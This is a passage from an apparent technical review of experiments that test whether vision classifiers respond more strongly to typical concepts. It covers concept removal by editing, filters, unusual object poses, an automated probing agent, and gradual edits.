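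A unit that activates strongly for generated pictures of weightlifting may be responding to something else in photographs. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore took photographs that strongly activated a unit and told an image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, to remove the named concept. They tested selected units in the last feature layer of a ResNet50 trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. When the editor removed a volcano or a steam train, the activation of the corresponding unit fell almost to zero. Removing or altering a barometer lowered the activation of a third unit.

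The network computes its class scores from these units, so a change in one of them affects the scores directly. But an edit that removes a whole volcano also changes many other features, so the fall in one unit's activation does not measure the total effect on the class score.

Zaigrajew and colleagues report that some edits went wrong. For one unit, the editor failed to remove the concept from two of the photographs they show. For another, the removals were largely successful, but the editor altered unrelated features, and the activation rose in one of six photographs. Edited images also sometimes had a different resolution from the originals, and when the researchers edited more images, they noticed that this could lower activations artificially. They conclude that people still need to inspect the edits, since a surprising result could mean either that the unit has the wrong name or that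 the editor left artefacts.

Choosing photographs with unusually high activations can also exaggerate the effect of removing a concept. Suppose a unit has an average activation of 1 for photographs of volcanoes, and a researcher picks one that gives 5. Replacing its volcano with an ordinary one would probably lower the activation by about 4, even though the picture would still show a volcano. Some of the decrease after removing the volcano may therefore have nothing to do with the missing concept. Editing randomly chosen photographs of volcanoes would reduce this problem.

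### Removing concepts from pixels and from features

In the studies so far, an editor changed the image and the network then computed new features. Researchers can also leave the image unchanged and remove the concept from the features. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tests both methods and reports very different results.

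They looked for two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of concepts that is enough to preserve a prediction when all others are removed. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose removal changes the prediction. Using sets matters because a classifier may have more than one way to recognise an object. If either the sea or a hull is enough for it to predict "ship", removing only the sea will have no effect, even though the classifier uses the sea. So if removing a single concept doesn't lower the probability, that is weak evidence that the concept doesn't matter.

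Canizales and colleagues represented each concept by a direction in CLIP's feature space, which they found from captions such as "a photo of a" followed by the concept's name. In the simplest case, with one concept and a direction c of length 1, their own method for erasing the concept from features x is

new features = x − (x · c) × c

For example, if x is (5, 0) and c is (0.6, 0.8), then x · c is 3 and the new features are (3.2, −2.4). They are at right angles to c, so the measured strength of the concept is now zero. But both features have changed, and there may be no real photograph with features like these.

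Erasing a single concept from the features often changed the prediction. When CLIP itself was the classifier, one method of erasing "reptile" changed the prediction for 99% of the frog photographs analysed, and another changed it for 63%.

Canizales and colleagues then used a diffusion model to remove some of the concepts in their contrastive explanations from the images themselves. They removed the sea and freight from pictures of ships, "racks" (antlers) and wildlife from deer, the driver and parking from cars, and the marsh and aquarium from frogs. They usually filled the removed areas with white, but also tried putting ships on dirt or grass. The classifiers still predicted the original class for 96% of the edited images.

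To find out why, the researchers measured the concepts in the features of the edited images and found that the removed ones were still present. They suggest that the networks infer the missing concepts from context, such as the sea from a ship on a white background.

That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the direction for "sea" overlaps with the direction for "ship", because the two often appear together in captions and pictures. If the cosine similarity between the directions were 0.5, an image whose features pointed exactly in the "ship" direction would have a similarity of 0.5 to "sea" without any inference about water. Erasing "sea" from the features would then also remove part of "ship", which could explain why erasure changed predictions much more often than editing did.

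Another of their checks suggests that erasing a concept from the features removed only part of it and could also affect other concepts. They trained a separate detector to measure horns in ResNet18's features. Erasing "horns" lowered the detector's average reading from 0.65 to 0.42, and erasing "wings" instead lowered it to 0.61.

The edits could also have had a large effect on the class scores despite the figure of 96%. Each picture set had only ten classes, so there were few similar classes that a ship without the sea could be mistaken for. If the score for "ship" fell from 9 to 4 and the next-highest class score was 2, the prediction would still be "ship". The drop in probability or, better, the change in class score would have been more informative than the predicted class alone.

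### Suppressing shape, texture or colour with filters

Instruction-guided editors can remove very specific concepts, but it is hard to know what else they change. Filters are easier to check because they apply the same rule to every image. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) used filters to re-examine a well-known claim that CNNs rely mainly on texture and people mainly on shape.

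That claim comes largely from a 2019 study by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. They combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of clocks, and recorded which class people and networks chose. Burgert and colleagues object that the texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more evidence for the texture class. The supposed textures also contained colours and pieces of shape. People answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

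Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how many correct answers remained. They used four changes:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid.
- To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely preserves edges.
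- To remove colour, they turned the image grey.

The test used 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 broad categories, such as "airplane" and "knife". Twenty people saw each photograph in only one version, for a fifth of a second, and then chose its category from an alphabetical list. The networks classified the same images. The table gives accuracy on the changed images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

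| Classifier | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
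| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Disrupting local shape reduced accuracy by far the most. The ResNet50 with basic training kept only 27.6% of its accuracy, compared with 79.5% when the filter reduced texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. Modern training more than doubled the same network's resistance to shuffling small pieces of the image, so this reliance is not a fixed property of the architecture. The CLIP network's results were closest to people's.

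The evidence for local shape is strong, but the comparison with texture is less fair than it looks in the table. Burgert and colleagues tested similar filter settings on 800 images. By their measures, shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left 18% of the shape information, while the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture. A network might have lost much more accuracy if the filter had removed as much texture as the shuffling removed shape. The basic ResNet50 also lost about a fifth of its accuracy when texture was reduced, while people lost only about a fiftieth, so that network depended on texture more than people did.

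Burgert and colleagues also suppressed two kinds of information at once, and the results strengthened the case for shape. Networks did best when only shape remained, did worse with only texture, and lost almost all their accuracy with only colour. However, networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

Filters also have side effects. Shuffling creates straight edges between pieces that do not belong together, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that these artefacts can affect a network independently of the missing shape. Some networks may also have performed better on filtered images because their training included similar distortions.

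The choice of photographs may matter for questions about typicality, because networks might depend on different information when an object looks unusual. Burgert and colleagues mostly selected the pictures that a ResNet50 classified most confidently. If typical pictures get higher scores, as the 2015 study by Lake and colleagues suggests, these pictures were probably quite typical of their categories.

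A filter also cannot target a concept such as "beak" or "stripes". For example, turning a picture of a banana grey removes every colour in the scene, not just the yellow of the fruit. Filters are better for finding out which broad kinds of information matter, and editors are better for testing particular concepts.

### Using a concept without preferring its typical form

If removing a concept changes nothing else in the image and lowers the class score, the classifier uses that concept. It may still treat typical and atypical versions of the concept the same way.

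Let s again be the strength of a zebra's stripes, with 0 for no stripes, 1 for weak stripes and 2 for typical ones. The linear readout gives a class score of 3s − 1, and the distance-to-prototype readout gives 5 − 3(s − 2)². A third possibility is a presence readout, which gives 5 if there are any stripes and −1 if there are none.

| Readout | Score without stripes | Score with weak stripes | Score with typical stripes | Fall when typical stripes are removed | Fall when weak stripes are removed |
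|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Distance to prototype | −7 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 9 |
| Presence | −1 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Removing typical stripes lowers the score in all three cases. The score falls by 6 with both the linear and the presence readout, although only the linear readout gives typical stripes a higher score than weak ones. A larger fall would be no better evidence of a preference for typical stripes, because a presence readout could produce a fall of any size.

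Removing stripes from zebra photographs could reveal a preference for typical stripes if researchers compared how far the zebra score falls when the stripes are typical and when they are weak. The score would fall further for typical stripes under the first two readouts, and equally for both under the presence readout. Unlike comparing the original scores, comparing the falls can cancel the effect of the background. If a grassy background adds 2 points to a zebra's score both before and after the edit, subtracting one score from the other removes those points. The comparison can still mislead if the background changes how much the stripes matter, or if the editor removes strong stripes less completely than weak ones.

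None of these studies made the comparison. It would need ratings of how typical the concept looks in each photograph, as well as class scores for the originals and the edited copies. A more direct approach is to keep the concept in the picture and change how typical it looks.

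## Giving a concept a more typical or less typical look

Changing how a concept looks tests the prototype hypothesis more directly than removing the concept, if people can still recognise it and agree that it looks less typical. For example, a zebra with faint or crooked stripes is still striped.

The most relevant experiments were designed for other purposes, such as finding or repairing weaknesses in classifiers. They mostly made things look less typical, not more, and usually recorded whether the classifier's answer was correct, not how high the class score was.

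### Snowy roads and wooden wheels

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, developed an automatic method for changing one concept throughout a collection of photographs. It has two steps:

1. A segmentation model, which assigns each pixel to a kind of thing, finds a concept such as "road" or "grass".
2. Style transfer, which repaints part of an image with the colours and textures of another picture, gives the concept a new look. A road can become snowy, for example, or a wheel wooden.

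The researchers used two segmentation models, one able to detect 182 concepts and the other 1,230. A photograph counted as containing a concept if the concept covered at least 100 pixels, or about 0.2% of an ImageNet picture. The researchers chose 14 styles by hand, including snow, gravel, wood, flowers and graffiti, and used three sample pictures of each. They then measured how much accuracy fell for each class on the changed photographs.

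The effect varied greatly between classes. When the look of grass changed, the accuracy of a VGG16 network trained on ImageNet fell by 25% for "croquet ball" but did not change for "collie". The class "groom" was sensitive to changes in dresses, "race car" to changes in roads, and "tench" to changes in people. ImageNet's test collection has only 50 pictures per class, so the fall for croquet balls represents about a dozen pictures at most.

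Two networks trained on the same photographs could also react very differently to the same change. Changing the look of trees lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on "three-toed sloth" by more than 30%, but VGG16's by less than 5%. The two networks were about equally accurate overall (75.8% and 73.7%). So even if most of ImageNet's sloth photographs show ordinary-looking trees, that alone doesn't determine how much a network depends on the trees.

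These results are good evidence that the look of an object's surroundings can affect a classifier's output. They are weaker evidence about typicality, because nobody rated how typical the edited concepts looked. A snowy road is an atypical road, but a lawn with the texture of graffiti may no longer count as grass. If it doesn't, the edit has in effect removed the grass, and the result can't show whether the classifier responds more strongly to typical grass than to atypical grass.

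The size of the effect does not clearly follow typicality either. Giving plants a floral look lowered accuracy on "damselfly" by 15% more than making them snowy did, although damselflies and snow rarely appear together. Across concepts, the networks were more sensitive to graffiti and autumn colours than to wood or metal, even though autumn colours are normal for a tree and metal is not. The order could be different for trees alone, but busy or colourful textures may lower accuracy more than plain ones, however typical they look.

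### Correcting a network's response to snow

Santurkar and colleagues also tried to make a network process a concept's unusual look as if it were the usual one. They changed the weights of a single layer, adapting a method that two of them, David Bau and Antonio Torralba, had developed with other colleagues for image generators.

Suppose a layer receives one feature for tarmac and one for snow, and computes

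road signal = 3 × tarmac + 0 × snow

With weights (3, 0), an ordinary road with features (1, 0) gives a signal of 3, while a snow-covered road with features (0, 1) gives 0. Changing the second weight from 0 to 3 raises the snowy road's signal to 3 and leaves the ordinary road's signal unchanged. In a real network, the researchers record the snowy road's features just before a layer and the original road's features just after it. They then look for a small, restricted change to the layer's weights that makes it turn the snowy road's input features into the original road's output features.

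They made this change to VGG16 using one photograph of a police van, in which they had replaced the road with snow. They then tested the network on real photographs of vehicles and other road-related objects in snow. The photographs covered seven classes, most with about 20 pictures each. The network made fewer errors in several classes, none of which was the class in the edited photograph. The side effects were small, as the network correctly classified three fewer of the 246 ImageNet test pictures that contained snow.

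This is better evidence than the drops in accuracy alone. The test photographs were real, so style transfer cannot have caused the errors. The vehicles must also have been visible enough to recognise, because changing how the network processed snow corrected some of the errors.

However, the snow could also have caused those errors by raising the score of another class, such as ImageNet's snowplow class, without lowering the score of the correct one. Processing snow as ordinary road would help in that case too, so the correction does not show that the network responded more strongly to typical roads.

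Santurkar and colleagues repeated the correction with many combinations of concepts and styles. They counted only photographs that the network had classified correctly before the style transfer, and measured

errors corrected = (errors before correction − errors after correction) / errors before correction

For example, if a network misclassifies 40 of the changed photographs before the correction and 30 afterwards, the correction has fixed 25% of the errors. With three examples from one class, the method often corrected more than 20% of the errors in other classes. It also worked on new samples of the same style, such as a different wood texture. Ordinary retraining on the same examples helped with the class they came from, but in other classes it usually caused more errors than it corrected.

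The success across classes suggests that an unusual look disturbs something the classes share, such as the network's features for roads or wheels. But the benchmark cannot show how common this is, because it includes only concepts whose change lowered accuracy by at least 15% in three or more classes. It also excludes cases where the concept overlapped heavily with the object to be classified, because a poodle with a completely different texture may be impossible to tell from another dog. It therefore provides less evidence about concepts like ears and beaks than about roads and grass.

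### Familiar objects in unusual poses

Turning an object over can make it look very unusual without changing its shape, colour or material. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used this to test Inception-v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the best 30 (20 vehicles and 10 street objects such as traffic lights). They rendered each object against a plain background so that the network couldn't use the surroundings.

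The network classified 83.23% of the pictures correctly when the objects appeared in common views. This is higher than its 77.45% accuracy on ImageNet photographs, so the artificial look of the objects was not a serious problem. When the objects appeared in random poses, the median accuracy for the 30 objects was 3.09%.

Strange angles explain only part of this drop. The random poses also changed the object's position and distance from the camera, and the network's correct answers were concentrated among objects close to the camera, so many of the errors may have occurred because the object looked small.

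In a more controlled test, Alcorn and colleagues started with 100 poses of each object, all of which the network had classified correctly. They then changed one aspect of the pose at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The table gives the typical error rate and the typical size of the smallest change that caused an error.

| What changed | Errors | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
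| Position left or right | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Position up or down | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance from the camera | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Turning around the vertical axis (yaw) | 69% | 10.31° |
| Tipping forwards or backwards (pitch) | 83% | 8.02° |
| Tipping sideways (roll) | 81% | 9.17° |

Moving an object sideways hardly makes it less typical, yet it led to errors 42% of the time. One likely reason is that the starting poses were random ones that the network happened to get right. They were not necessarily typical, and many may have been close to poses it got wrong. This would also make the smallest changes that caused errors look more alarming than they are, since each is the smallest found in many attempts.

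Still, rotating an object caused more errors than moving it sideways, and tipping it caused more errors than turning it around the vertical axis, which leaves an upright car on its wheels. This fits the prototype hypothesis, because people often photograph cars from different sides but rarely upside down. Correct answers also clustered around several separate angles, as expected if an object has several typical views. The network was far more accurate across poses for ball-like objects, whose look changes little when they rotate.

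However, typical views are also the most frequent ones in the training data. Alcorn and colleagues found evidence that ImageNet contains few pictures of the unusual poses. To test whether training on such poses would help, they trained an AlexNet on ImageNet and misclassified poses of the 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses of those objects was 6.7%, compared with 99.67% for an ordinary AlexNet. On seven objects not used in training, the error rate fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%.

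Training a network on many poses of a particular object can thus almost eliminate its preference for typical views of that object. The network didn't learn to recognise objects in unusual poses in general, but 30 objects may have been too few for that.

The study also reports that AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the unusual poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. But an ordinary AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so Inception-v3's errors barely helped predict AlexNet's. The specific wrong answers are better evidence of a shared weakness, because 10.1% of AlexNet's and 27.7% of ResNet-50's matched Inception-v3's, although 999 wrong classes were possible.

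### Later networks and human viewers

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) selected poses more carefully and also tested people. They took 3D models of objects from 51 ImageNet classes, all of which an EfficientNet classified correctly when upright. They rendered each object in 180 random rotations and selected one that EfficientNet still got right and, where possible, one that it got wrong. With the upright views, this gave 147 pictures, all without a background.

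People and AI models then chose between the correct name and one plausible wrong name, so guessing would be right half the time. The models included five vision networks, among them a ConvNeXt (a CNN) and several vision transformers, as well as models that process both images and language. A vision network's answer was whichever of the two classes had the higher output. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

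| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks (average) | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
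| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

The vision networks were almost perfect on upright objects and much worse on rotated ones, but small rotations did little harm. When the researchers turned objects only 10° from their usual pose, the five networks' accuracy ranged from 91.1% to 100%. This supports the suspicion that the very small rotations in the 2018 study caused errors mainly because the objects were already in difficult poses.

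The average of 67.1% probably exaggerates the difficulty of a randomly rotated object, because almost half of the rotated pictures were ones that EfficientNet had got wrong. The five networks averaged 54.2% on those and 80.0% on the others. According to Ollikka and colleagues, EfficientNet fails on only 14.5% of random poses. If the selected pictures are otherwise representative, the networks' accuracy on random rotations would be about

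0.145 × 54.2% + 0.855 × 80.0% = 76%

That is still far below their accuracy on upright objects. The drop occurred in both CNNs and transformers, which suggests that difficulty with unusual poses is not specific to CNNs.

Both Gemini models did almost as well on rotated objects as people with unlimited time, so poor performance on them is not inevitable. Ollikka and colleagues could not tell whether Gemini's advantage came from its training data or something else, such as an ability to reconsider the picture after reading the two possible answers. All the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so the differences between companies' models may not hold for current ones.

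People showed a similar preference for typical views when they saw a picture for only 40 milliseconds, but their errors differed from the networks'. The networks mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs looked like matches, while most people recognised it from its overall structure. The networks sometimes recognised jellyfish better than people did, possibly because they could use the fine patterns on the animal's body.

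Neither study changes the look of a single concept, such as an ear or a wheel. Rotating an object changes the look of all its parts at once and can hide some of them. If a watch is turned away from the camera, a classifier may fail because the watch face is hidden rather than because it looks unusual. A cleaner test would rotate objects only within the plane of the picture, which keeps the same parts visible. But Ollikka and colleagues note that networks trained on randomly rotated pictures do well on such rotations, so the result would depend on how the network was trained.

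### An agent that chooses what to change

In the experiments so far, researchers decided in advance what to change. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, gave this task to an AI agent called SAIA, which is based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent looks for attributes that raise or lower a classifier's score for an object that is present in the picture. It works as follows:

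1. It examines pictures with high scores and proposes several explanations, for example that the classifier prefers teddy bears in educational settings.
2. It generates new pictures or edits existing ones to test the explanations, and measures the scores.
3. Once it has settled on an explanation, a separate language model writes descriptions of ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low. An image generator produces them.
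4. If the two groups' average scores are not far enough apart, the agent studies the exceptions and starts again.

In the teddy bear example, the agent found that pictures of children interacting with the bear scored highest, rather than educational settings in general. The agent usually stopped after two to four rounds, and the researchers set a limit of ten.

The final check uses new pictures, so it is fairer than keeping only the edits that raised a score. Although the agent can edit a single picture in the second step, the final check compares two groups of different pictures, so it doesn't test the effect of changing one thing alone. For example, a generator that draws a teddy bear with a child may also make the bear larger or brighter.

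To check the agent's explanations, Li and colleagues built 130 artificial models that respond most strongly to known features. Each model combines an object detector with a second network that checks for an attribute, such as whether a bench is wooden. The model returns the detector's normal score if the attribute is present and a reduced score if it is absent. The 18 types of attribute include colours, materials, settings, and the age or gender of people in the picture.

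Li and colleagues mainly measured how often an explanation correctly predicted whether a picture would score high or low, using 20 newly generated pictures. On average, SAIA's explanations improved over successive rounds and did almost as well as correct descriptions of the models. They also did better than those of a similar agent that did not revise its conclusions, even when the researchers ran ten copies of that agent and kept the best explanation.

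Ten further models each had preferences for two attributes. SAIA identified both attributes in four of the five models where a full score required both, but in only one of the five where either was enough, perhaps because it tended to stop after finding the first. The agent without revision never identified both.

In one of SAIA's failures, a model gave full scores to benches that were wooden or on a beach, but SAIA concluded that the model responded more strongly to traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. Li and colleagues suggest that this happened because traditional park benches are often wooden. Typicality itself did not affect the model's scores. A rule about material can therefore look like a response to typicality if typical examples usually have that material.

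The agent may also find typical preferences more easily than atypical ones. Li and colleagues built some models with preferences that run against common associations, such as an apron detector that gives higher scores when a man wears the apron. SAIA's explanations were less accurate for these models, although revision still improved them. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy partly to the language model's existing assumptions. The image generator can cause a similar problem, because it nearly always drew a man when prompted for a person wearing a tie. An experimenter who relied on such tools could find plenty of evidence for typical preferences just because atypical pictures were harder to think of or produce.

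Even a perfect result on the benchmark would not show that SAIA can measure typicality, because the artificial models only distinguish between an attribute's presence and its absence. They don't give a typical wooden bench a higher score than an odd one.

### Typical settings in CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also applied SAIA to two widely used networks, CLIP and YOLOv8. CLIP's score was the similarity between a picture and a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist". YOLOv8 detects objects, in this case for self-driving cars. The agent concluded that CLIP responded more strongly to teachers in classrooms and scientists in traditional laboratories, and that YOLOv8 responded more strongly to pedestrians near crosswalks and bikers seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

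The researchers checked these explanations with real photographs that had or lacked the attribute. The table gives the average score with the attribute and then without it.

| Object and attribute | Generated pictures | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher in a classroom (CLIP) | 0.22; 0.17 | 0.25; 0.23 |
| Scientist in a traditional laboratory (CLIP) | 0.22; 0.16 | 0.21; 0.17 |
| Biker from a favoured angle (YOLOv8) | 0.35; 0.32 | 0.18; 0.03 |
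| Pedestrian near a crosswalk (YOLOv8) | 0.54; 0.33 | 0.49; 0.07 |

All the differences go in the predicted direction, and most of the attributes seem typical of the object, so the results support the image version of the prototype hypothesis, at least for settings and viewing angles. For CLIP, however, the differences were smaller in real photographs than in generated ones. For a fifth example, wine glasses, the difference shrank from 0.06 to 0.01. The generator may have made settings such as classrooms and laboratories more stereotypical than real ones.

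The larger differences for YOLOv8 in real photographs are also hard to interpret. People on a crosswalk may be closer to the camera or less hidden by parked cars than other pedestrians, and either could raise the score. Adding a crosswalk to a photograph without changing the person would better test whether making an image more typical raises the score. None of these results involve ImageNet classes, and the CLIP results do not use ordinary class scores.

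### Pictures assembled from separate pieces

A classifier can predict the right class from a patchwork of unrelated pieces, without a typical whole. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (Herdt and Otero Baguer, 2025) describes a method for explaining which concepts lead a network to predict a class. For each ImageNet class, Herdt and Otero Baguer used these explanations to select six pieces of ImageNet pictures, none of which a ResNet50 assigned to that class on its own. When they combined the six pieces into one image, the network assigned it to the intended class for 710 of the 1,000 classes.

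A simple calculation shows how this could happen. A ResNet50 averages its features over all positions, so if the pieces are equally large and don't affect one another's features, the combined image's score for each class is the average of the pieces' scores. Suppose the intended class is "school bus" and each of six pieces scores 4 for it. Each piece also scores 6 for a different rival class and 0 for the other five rivals.

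| Class | Score in a single piece | Score in the combined image |
|---|---|---|
| School bus | 4 in every piece | 4 |
| Each of the six rivals | 6 in one piece, 0 in the others | 1 |

"School bus" ranks second for every piece but first for the combined image, because its score is consistent across the pieces while the scores of other classes vary. The prediction changed because the competing classes' scores fell, not because the score for "school bus" rose.

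Real pieces affect one another, especially where they meet, and Herdt and Otero Baguer's explanations may select pieces that complement each other in a more interesting way. But the example shows why the network can classify the combined image correctly without responding strongly to it. An ordinary photograph of a school bus might score 15, and the network could still assign a patchwork that scores 4 to the same class.

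The choice of pieces depended on the network's own explanations. That would be a serious problem for estimating how often random pieces produce the right class, but it matters less for showing that a prediction doesn't require a typical whole. Showing this takes only some pictures that lack a typical whole and that the network still assigns to the intended class, however hard they were to find. Herdt and Otero Baguer found such pictures for most classes, but the ResNet50 is a CNN, and attention in a vision transformer could combine the pieces quite differently.

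The result fits Burgert and colleagues' finding that networks usually keep most of their accuracy when the pieces of a picture are shuffled. It also helps explain why unusual poses are so difficult for classifiers. Cutting up a picture can leave a wheel or a window looking normal, while turning a bus on its roof changes how every wheel and window looks but keeps their arrangement. Classifiers may therefore depend more on whether the parts look typical than on whether the whole does.

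An image that is atypical as a whole is therefore not necessarily evidence against the prototype hypothesis. The pieces for "school bus" might include very typical windows and wheels, even though the combined image doesn't look like a typical bus. Researchers could test this by replacing one piece with a less typical version of the same part and keeping the others unchanged. If typical parts matter, the score for "school bus" should fall.

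## Changing a concept by degrees

Most of the edits described so far produce two pictures, one with the original look and one with a changed look. Comparing them can show that the change affects the classifier's response, but not how the classifier would respond to a smaller or larger change. The table gives invented class scores for five classifiers as a zebra's stripes go from very weak to strongly exaggerated.

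| Shape of the response | Very weak | Weak | Typical | Exaggerated | Strongly exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Levels off | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Peaks at the typical strength | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaks later | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Jumps | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In every row, the score rises by 4 from very weak to typical stripes, so the differences between rows are clear only in the whole series. The first four rows support the edit version of the prototype hypothesis, because each step from very weak to typical stripes raises the score. The last row gives it little support, since weak stripes score as high as typical ones. Only the third row supports the peak version.

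A badly chosen pair can also hide an effect completely. In the third row, very weak and strongly exaggerated stripes both score 1, so comparing those two pictures would suggest that stripes don't matter.

### Measuring the response to gradual edits

Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, developed a way to measure how a network's output changes over a series of edits. They give the example of a young person whose hair gradually turns from brown to grey to white. A network that estimates age might first raise its estimate, then lower it, because some young people dye their hair white or platinum blonde. In the paper's 2025 version, they compare this to a drug that helps at a moderate dose but not at an extremely high one.

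To make the pictures, they mostly used an instruction-guided editor based on a diffusion model. At each step of generation, the model estimates the noise in the picture both with and without the written instruction. The editor then combines the two estimates:

estimate used = estimate without instruction + g × (estimate with instruction − estimate without instruction)

The number g is called the guidance scale. If the estimates for one value are 0.2 without the instruction and 0.3 with it, a scale of 1 gives 0.3 and a scale of 5 gives 0.7. Raising the scale therefore pushes the picture further toward what the instruction describes. For a photograph of a light-furred dog, the instruction was to make the fur black, and the scale went from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15, which gives 92 pictures.

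The researchers ran every picture through the network and calculated the expected property gradient magnitude:

gradient magnitude = average of |slope of the output| over all pictures in the series

The slope at a picture is half the difference between the outputs for its two neighbours. The first and last pictures have only one neighbour, so the slope there is the difference between the outputs for the picture and that neighbour. Suppose the outputs for five pictures are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Every slope is 0.2, so the gradient magnitude is 0.2. If the outputs are instead 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the slopes are 0.3, 0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.3. Their average size, and so the gradient magnitude, is also 0.2, even though the first and last outputs are the same.

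The measure can therefore detect a response that a before-and-after comparison would miss. But in this example it gives a steady rise and a peak the same value, so researchers need to look at the curve itself to distinguish between versions of the hypothesis.

A high gradient magnitude may also be due to noise. To test for this, Penzel and Denzler shuffled the outputs 10,000 times and recalculated the measure each time. If the output is unrelated to the strength of the edit, the real order should give a value similar to those of the shuffled orders. A smooth curve usually has smaller slopes than its shuffled versions, because shuffling puts very different outputs next to each other. They counted a result as significant if fewer than 1% of the shuffled orders gave a value as extreme as the real one.

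This test shows that the output changes systematically along the series, but not that the intended concept causes the change.

### What the gradual edits showed

Penzel and Denzler first trained three copies of ConvMixer, a CNN, to tell cats from dogs. They trained one on ordinary photographs, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. When they darkened the fur of a light-furred dog in one picture, both networks with biased training changed their answers to follow the fur colour. The ordinary network still answered "dog", although its score for "cat" rose. The gradient magnitudes were similar, at 0.0099 for the ordinary network and 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the other two. The difference was clearer when the researchers lightened the fur in all the test pictures of dark cats. The average was then 0.0015 for the ordinary network and 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the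 other two.

In a sense, these results fit the edit version. Dark fur was typical of cats for the network trained only on dark cats, and lightening it made the network less likely to classify the picture as a cat. However, fur colour also separated the two classes perfectly in the biased training pictures, so the network may have used it as a reliable clue rather than responding more strongly to a typical look.

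Averages over many pictures can also distort the shape of the response. The 2025 version reports that the networks changed their answers at different guidance scales for different pictures. If the outputs for three pictures jump from 0.1 to 0.9 at the second, third and fourth steps respectively, their average goes 0.1, 0.37, 0.63, 0.9, which looks like a steady rise. Similarly, sharp peaks at different places could average out to something close to a plateau.

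A second experiment edited images with a simple rule instead of a generative editor. Some collections of skin photographs show colourful patches next to harmless moles, and a network can wrongly learn that a patch means the skin is healthy. Penzel and Denzler blended such patches into photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer, gradually making them more opaque. The table gives the average gradient magnitude for networks trained in different ways.

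| Network | No patches in training | Patches on half of the harmless moles | ImageNet training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.00061 | 0.00531 | 0.00062 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.00018 | 0.00495 | 0.00066 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.00001 | 0.00519 | 0.00081 |
| Vision transformer | 0.00016 | 0.00208 | 0.00129 |

All four architectures learned to respond to the patches, but the vision transformer responded less than half as strongly as the three CNNs. A half-transparent patch is weaker rather than less typical, so the experiment is more relevant to how networks use a concept than to the prototype hypothesis.

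For a third experiment, they trained eight architectures to recognise whether a person in a photograph was young, and gradually turned one young person's hair grey. In all eight, networks that started from ImageNet training responded more strongly to the change, on average, than networks that started from random weights. The response also fluctuated considerably during training. One pair of networks classified the original photograph correctly after every round of training, but the effect of grey hair on their answers kept changing. According to the 2025 version, the score for "young" often fell rapidly once the hair reached a certain point, more like a threshold than a steady decline. Grey hair had almost no effect in a photograph of a second person, perhaps because the person's make-up was a stronger sign of youth. The curve for one photograph may therefore not hold for another.

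The last experiment used real photographs, which avoided errors from image editing. Penzel and Denzler put toy animals on a turntable and used CLIP to measure the similarity between each view and descriptions of the animal. For the toy stegosaurus, similarity was highest from the side and lowest from the front or back. For the elephant and giraffe, it peaked at other angles. An upside-down 3D model of a frog scored lower than an upright one.

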